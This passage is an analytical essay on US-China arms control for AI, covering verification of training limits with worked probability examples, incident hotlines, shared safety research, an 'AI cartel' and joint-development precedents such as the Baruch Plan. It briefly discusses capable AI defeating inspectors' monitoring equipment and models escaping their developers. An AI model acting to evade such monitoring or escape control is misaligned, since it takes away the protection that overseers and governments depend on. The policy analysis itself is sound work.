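People can reveal breaches that instruments would miss, as a defector did with Iraq's biological weapons programme. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among the methods states could use soonest, though they consider it unclear how effective these three would be.

The chance that an insider will report a hidden project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 200 people know and each is 1 per cent likely to report it, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. If only 20 know, it is 18 per cent. These figures assume that people decide independently, but in practice a state could choose loyal staff and threaten their families.

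Interviews have similar limits. Inspectors can question engineers separately and look for contradictions, but a small group can rehearse its story. Better lie detectors might help, though Baker and colleagues point out that governments could abuse them. A government may also be unable to share evidence from spies without exposing the source.

### How much a clean report is worth

In one version of RAND's game, a government should hold back only if it is more than 60 per cent confident that its rival will too. Suppose it is 50 per cent confident before any inspection. The inspectors either report a breach or report nothing. They wrongly accuse an honest state 5 per cent of the time, and they detect a real breach with probability d. If they report nothing, the government's confidence becomes

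(0.5 × 0.95)/(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × (1 − d)) = 0.95/(1.95 − d)

If inspectors detect half of all breaches, a clean report raises the government's confidence in the other state's compliance to about 66 per cent, which is enough for it to hold back. If they detect 30 per cent, confidence reaches only about 58 per cent, which is not enough. The minimum detection rate needed is about 37 per cent, so in this example inspectors who miss most breaches can still prevent a race.

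The calculation assumes that the government knows both error rates, though nobody has yet tried most of these methods against a determined state. It also assumes that the rival has already decided whether to cheat. But a good chance of detection would deter some cheating, so a government might start with more than 50 per cent confidence that its rival is complying.

A rival that cheats can also choose where to do it. Suppose inspectors would detect 95 per cent of breaches at declared sites but only 30 per cent at hidden ones. The rival will use a hidden site, and a clean report will give 58 per cent confidence that it is complying, however good the power meters are. A different way to find hidden sites would help more than better meters. If two independent methods each detect 30 per cent of breaches, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, clean results from both raise confidence to about 65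 per cent. The second method adds almost nothing if both look for the same cooling towers.

A real treaty would require much more confidence than the 60 per cent threshold, which comes from a game in which the loser still does fairly well. If one undetected breach could give the rival a decisive advantage, a government might want to be 90 per cent sure that the rival was complying, as in the stricter example from Katzke and Futerman. If the government started out 50 per cent sure, inspectors would have to detect about 89 per cent of breaches, and do so before the rival finished its model.

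### When a check raises an alarm

If inspectors report every month and wrongly accuse an honest state in 5 per cent of their reports, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year is 46 per cent. If the same inspectors detect half of all breaches, a government that was 90 per cent confident its rival was complying should regard a single accusation as only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A treaty that punished every accusation would probably collapse in its first year or two.

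Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses. The accusing state can ask for an explanation, then an investigation of the site, then closer monitoring there. If still not satisfied, it can demand that the other side temporarily switch off certain chips, or impose partial penalties. Suppose American satellites spot large chillers on an unlisted warehouse in Sichuan. China might show that the building is a cold store, or it might refuse to let anyone in. Refusal would be suspicious but would not prove a violation, since Iraq obstructed inspectors even when it had no weapons to hide.

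The accuser also has to work out who is responsible. A Chinese or American company might break the rule without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments to report breaches on their own territory, because they can usually discover them sooner than foreigners. A government that failed to report an obvious breach would come under suspicion itself.

### What a cap on training would miss

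A state that expects a treaty may stockpile chips before signing it. If the registry worked, the stockpile could not grow afterwards, so inspectors would mainly have to find the chips that already existed. The hidden chips would also wear out. But 100,000 of them could exceed the 10²⁶ limit in a month, so a year-long search might find them too late.

The owner could also divide a hidden stockpile of 10,000 chips equally between ten sites. Each site would be too small for satellites to recognise reliably, but together they could do nearly as much work as a single 10,000-chip cluster. Slow connections between sites make training less efficient, though newer methods need to exchange less data.

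Better algorithms weaken the cap every year. If the computing power that a dangerous model needs falls by two-thirds each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 10,000 in two years, which is roughly the smallest number that satellites can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can last indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. They also mention rules on chip production and large AI experiments as a costly way to gain more time.

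Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training. Only one of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared sets a firm numerical limit on this, at 10²³ operations. A hundred H100s, which would fit in a shipping container, could perform that many operations in a month, so inspectors would be unlikely to be able to enforce the limit at hidden sites. They could test the finished models instead, but only the ones they were shown. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that AI capabilities are improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

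AI systems that do AI research may be the hardest case to verify. Thousands of copies of a model could design its successor without training anything, and a power sensor would register only ordinary use. Inspectors would have to know what the copies were working on, which is among the most valuable information a laboratory has. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, an automated system could examine the traffic inside a data centre and confirm that nobody was using approved models to develop unsafe AI, without revealing the details, but both governments would have to trust that system. Scher and Thiergart warn that checks that highly capable AI could not defeat may be very difficult to build, and models that can already break into a hardened company network might be able to break into the inspectors' equipment. Whistleblowers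 will also become less likely as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will need to know about a secret project.

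## Shared standards, incident channels and joint projects

Governments that cannot verify a limit on AI training can still cooperate in ways that depend less on inspection. Each option in the table requires more openness than the one above it, and each would address a different way that fear can lead to war.

| Option | What each side has to open | Link it would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| **Promises about human control** | Almost nothing | Automated systems escalate a crisis before leaders understand it |
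| **Incident channels** | Facts about a particular accident | A government mistakes an accident for an attack |
| **Shared safety standards** | Test methods and some results | Fear that the rival is cutting corners leads both sides to hurry |
| **Recognisable military AI** | Markings, hardware and audits of some weapons | Ordinary AI investment looks like a hidden military build-up |
| **Joint development** | Models, methods, staff and computing power | States race because they fear whoever wins |

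### Promises about human control

In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) states that the leaders also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. The White House's summary was narrower and did not rule out AI in the systems that detect an attack or advise a president. A president might therefore personally decide to use nuclear weapons, within minutes, because an AI had wrongly reported incoming missiles.

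Talks resumed under President Trump. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to a new round of discussions on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Neither side signed anything, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Officials discussed AI again in September during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) pointed out that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

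Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Thorbecke reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control". The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific but inconsistent. In an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" an AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that a human should be involved in launching any major operation. The first rule would prevent a ship's AI from shooting down an incoming missile by itself, but the other two probably would not.

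Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks mentioned Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two presidents could next put it in writing at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

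Even a written promise would be hard to check, since a software update could take the human out of the decision without changing the weapon's appearance. An officer who approves a hundred targets a minute is also barely "involved". But both governments have a reason to keep the promise, because neither wants its weapons to start a war by accident. The promise could therefore reduce the risk of the "flash war" that Miles Brundage fears. It would do little to ease the fear that one side will gain a decisive advantage, since a human could still order a disarming strike. It also hasn't slowed the competition. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the leaders met, and Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

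### Incident channels

The United States and China agreed at a summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government instead published its own list of results. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the incident channel and a regular AI dialogue as its seventh item. It also says that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

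The lists use different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and the Chinese one refers only to "AI". In a crisis, an American message about a "super intelligence incident" that meant only a faulty chatbot could alarm a Chinese officer who took the term in its usual sense.

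Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The history of hotlines suggests that such details matter. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev, and the two governments installed a direct teletype link the following year. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why nearby American carriers had launched aircraft. Soviet commanders might otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war. Two days later, the Soviet premier used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting.

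Hotlines and warnings have also failed, for several reasons:

- Nobody may answer. Chinese officials did not respond to the American embassy for hours after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001. In February 2023 China's defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.
- The message may not reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the warning did not get to the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the case he would have used to order a nuclear strike.
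- The government responsible may keep quiet. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident in 1986 until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation two days later.

AI adds a further difficulty, because a government may not know what has happened. A company would probably discover before its government that its model had escaped or attacked a foreign network, and might hesitate to admit it. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing therefore depends on rules that make companies report quickly to their own governments.

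A message also has to be believable. Suppose an American AI model disrupts Chinese banks, and Beijing thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it was an accident. Washington calls to say it was. If Washington would make that call 90 per cent of the time after an accident, but also 60 per cent of the time after an attack it had ordered, the call raises Beijing's estimate only to 78 per cent. A warning before the damage appears would be far more persuasive, because an attacker would seldom give up surprise. If Washington would manage an early warning after half of all accidents but only 5 per cent of attacks, receiving one would raise Beijing's estimate from 70 to 96 per cent, and not receiving one would lower it to 55 per cent. A government that sets up a channel and neglects to use it may therefore look guiltier than if it had never had one.

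Governments can also use talks to gather intelligence. Chow reports that former officials defended the renewed AI dialogue partly because it would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may have persuaded sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials could read it too, which gives them a reason to send delegates who know little.

### Research that rivals can share

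Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides gained from preventing an accidental explosion and the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked. The AI equivalent might be a method that reliably stops a system from copying or improving itself without human approval.

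American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common home of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of these papers have no foreign co-author. Bucknall and colleagues ask how far governments could safely extend this cooperation. They consider whether it would make AI in general more dangerous, help one rival more than the other, expose national secrets or give a partner the chance to do damage.

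| Area | What rivals could share | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Ways to prove how much computing power a training run used | A partner hides a flaw that later lets it fake compliance |
| **Protocols** | A definition of an AI incident; standards for guarding model weights | States bend the standard to favour their own companies |
| **Infrastructure** | Testing software; a shared research data centre | Partners misuse the computing power or tamper with the software |
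| **Evaluations** | Tests for false or biased answers | Techniques that draw out a model's full ability also help a rival improve its own |

They judge verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. A device that proves how many chips took part in a training run does not improve the model, and engineers can reduce the risk of hidden flaws by publishing the design and paying outsiders to attack it. Protocols mostly consist of what everyone already knows. Sharing evaluations is riskier because research on testing models can also make them more capable. For example, the finding that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers gave researchers both a better way to test models and a better way to use them.

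Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks of cooperation but not its benefits. This limits how useful their ranking is to a government, because the safest research to share may do least to calm a rival. Beijing would learn nothing about American cyber weapons from a joint test for biased answers. Verification is an exception, since it is fairly safe to work on together and directly addresses the fear of cheating. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a Cold War precedent. American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests, which led to progress on a treaty limiting them.

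### How a common standard can signal intent

A state that follows a safety standard may show that it is not sprinting for AGI, but only if the standard would be hard for a sprinting state to follow. Suppose the two governments agree that outside experts must test every new frontier model for three months before anyone uses it. A cautious state would lose little by waiting, while a state hoping to get ahead by a few months would lose most of the lead it wanted.

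Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing will hold back. If Beijing would accept the standard 80 per cent of the time when it intends to hold back and 40 per cent of the time when it intends to sprint, its acceptance raises Washington's estimate to 67 per cent, just above the 60 per cent that one version of RAND's game requires. If Beijing would be equally likely to accept in either case, its acceptance leaves the estimate at 50 per cent.

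Standards that apply only to released models do not show that a state is exercising restraint, because it can still advance quickly with models it keeps inside its laboratories. Standards that every leading company already meets do not show restraint either. A standard that covers internal use would be a stronger signal, but outsiders would need to see inside the laboratories to check compliance.

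Shared assessments of risk can help without such access. Experts from 30 countries, including the United States and China, contributed to an interim scientific report on AI safety in 2024. A joint report could supply some of the common knowledge that RAND's model requires, because each government would find it harder to dismiss the danger as the other's propaganda. Bucknall and colleagues warn that politics could distort such reports, which would remove this advantage.

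### Agreements among many states

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

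The Paris Call's alerts could still be useful. If OpenAI warned the other signatories that one of its models had escaped, the news would probably reach Beijing quickly, and it would come from several governments that had no reason to cover for Washington. But each company can decide when outside testing is appropriate, so signing reveals very little about a company's intentions. Neither of the two leading AI powers has joined, so the Paris Call also cannot directly restrain the race between them.

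Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported this in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot compel governments to meet that deadline, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press them to meet it.

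The United States is less likely than China to accept a UN framework. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation two months earlier, and American officials could reasonably suspect that Beijing wanted a forum where it would have more supporters. A UN agreement might still help the two rivals indirectly by supplying definitions and forms for reporting incidents that neither would have to accept from the other.

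### The AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control, so their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues proposes keeping AI-enabled weapons recognisable, a smaller goal than limiting AI itself. For example, a self-steering cargo ship needs no crew quarters, so a navy could fit one with missiles without outsiders noticing. Vaynman and Volpe want an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to prevent such confusion through common standards.

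Members of the cartel might put a cryptographic mark in every military AI system, run military AI on special chips, or develop it on networks with no connection to civilian ones. They might also require military systems to record their reasoning in a form people can follow. Auditors would check that members complied. States outside the cartel would have to meet the same standards before they could buy military AI from its members or receive their protection.

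Vaynman and Volpe argue that leading states would gain from these rules. A visible weapon deters enemies better than a hidden one, and states that can see each other's weapons keep the option of limiting them later. They doubt that one country could impose the standards alone, since American chip controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building competitive models. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not be enough either, because other states and private companies also matter.

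Companies might join for the money. Vaynman and Volpe give three examples of industries that accepted restrictions because staying out would have been worse or more expensive:

- Timber companies adopt the Forest Stewardship Council's standards because certified wood sells for more and large retailers insist on it.
- American chemical companies accepted the treaty banning chemical weapons when exclusion from regulated markets could have lost them $600 million a year.
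- Diamond companies benefit from the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep diamonds that finance wars off the market, because governments supply customs checks that no company could carry out alone.

Armed forces are large customers for AI, so governments could make compliance a condition of military contracts. The cartel could also start with commercial rules and add security rules later. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the main exporters of nuclear technology coordinate their sales, began partly as a way to keep competition fair.

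The proposal's main weakness is that a mark on military AI identifies only the weapons of states that follow the rules, since a cheat can leave it off. To find unmarked weapons, auditors would have to examine AI that its owner describes as civilian, which requires the intrusive access that Vaynman and Volpe think states will refuse. They hope that early standards would make later deception harder, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting inspections. This seems most plausible for drones, ships and missiles, which auditors can physically examine. It is much less plausible for cyber weapons, because an unmodified civilian model can attack a network.

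The cartel would also have less power over outsiders than the Nuclear Suppliers Group has. A country that wants a reactor needs parts and fuel from a few suppliers, but anyone can download and adapt an open-weight Chinese model. Vaynman and Volpe themselves say that AI lacks the choke points that would let a single state control it, and this lack also weakens a cartel.

They say in a note that the arrangement works only if a secret advantage would be short-lived and limited, and if nobody could use AGI to eliminate a rival at once. A cartel therefore best suits states that do not expect a decisive advantage. If leaders in Washington or Beijing come to expect one, they will have the strongest reason to cheat just when the other side is most afraid. The cartel could still prevent some false alarms before then, and a government that has seen its rival mark its weapons honestly for years may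 be slower to assume the worst.

### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for joint development is the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international ownership. Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, oversaw the first version. Their advisers concluded that inspectors could not reliably tell a nation's peaceful atomic plants from its military ones, so they proposed that an international authority control the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Any such plant under national control would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

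Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then arrange controls.

Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and uranium deposits to foreigners while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed relying on a promise. The United States also tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining,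 but the plan went no further. Stalin might have refused any plan, since he had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build a bomb.

The same dispute over timing would probably arise with AI. If the United States were ahead, it would want inspectors in Chinese data centres before it shared its models, and China would want the models before it admitted the inspectors. Small exchanges could reduce the risk to each side, and a good time to start them is before either has AGI. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, advises governments to make such benefits continuous and conditional on good behaviour, so that neither side can take everything at once and leave.

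### A consortium or a CERN for AI

The most complete proposal for a joint project is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis suggested in 2023. Its members would develop advanced AI together, share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else in the world. Any large training run outside the consortium would be a violation, as a national atomic plant would have been under the 1946 Baruch Plan, so inspectors would not have to work out the run's purpose.

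Other proposals are modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954, which does no military work and publishes its results. However, people use the phrase "CERN for AI" loosely. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, applied it in 2025 to a European programme of very large AI data centres. That programme may help European industry, but it does not include the United States or China.

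A joint project could weaken the motive to race more than any other option, because the loser would get most of what the winner had. In the RAND example, a state needs 60 per cent confidence before it holds back when the loser's payoff is 40 per cent of the winner's. Raising that payoff to 90 per cent would lower the requirement to 10 per cent.

The history of nuclear cooperation gives reason to doubt such guarantees. The Manhattan Project included British and Canadian scientists, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation with Britain would continue after the war. Congress, which did not know about the agreement, passed a law in 1946 that ended most of the sharing. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Since that promise between close allies lasted less than two years, China would want something firmer than a signed American promise, such as its own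 copy of each model or its own staff in control of part of the hardware.

Theft is another problem for joint projects. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union detailed plans of the atomic bomb, came to Los Alamos with the British team. If each of ten member states has an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious leak in a given year, the consortium has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one. Leaks between partners would do less harm than in a race, since the partners share the results anyway, but leaks to terrorists or to states outside the project would do more harm, because the stolen model might be the most capable in the world.

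A monopoly on advanced AI would also concentrate a great deal of power. The partners could require several governments to approve every important use, so that no president or general could act alone. But the army of the country hosting the project's computers could seize them. Splitting the hardware between countries would make a seizure less useful, but it would also slow the work and cause more disputes.

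International projects are often slow. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor whose members include China, Russia and the United States, is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall and colleagues note that private companies may overtake it. A similar delay would ruin an AI consortium unless its members stopped everyone else from going ahead. To do that, they would need to detect hidden training runs and monitor AI systems that do research, which no existing method can do reliably.

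Excluding China would make a joint project easier to start but less useful for keeping the peace. Democracies that pooled their chips and researchers would look to Beijing like one larger closed programme with a bigger lead. If the bloc kept its results to itself and the loser's payoff in the RAND example fell from 40 to 20 per cent of the winner's, the confidence required for restraint would rise to 80 per cent. The International Space Station is a partial precedent. China never joined, American law has severely restricted NASA's contacts with it since 2011, and China finished its own station in 2022. China had planned a station long before that law, so exclusion was not the only reason it built one, but the two programmes now know less about each other than partners would.

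Mueller sees one way a bloc might still reassure Beijing. Chinese leaders might fear a multinational project less than a purely American one if they believed that America's allies would restrain the United States. The allies would need a real veto, and Beijing would need to know that they had it.

A smaller project, such as the international data centre for AI safety research that Bucknall and colleagues discuss, would avoid some of these problems. States could share it without giving up their own programmes. A partner might still misuse its time on the machines or tamper with them, but each could watch what the others were doing there, and a failure would not give anyone a superintelligence. Engineers could also use the site to test verification devices. If the governments came to trust it, it could later serve as the protected computer on which inspectors re-run samples of declared training.
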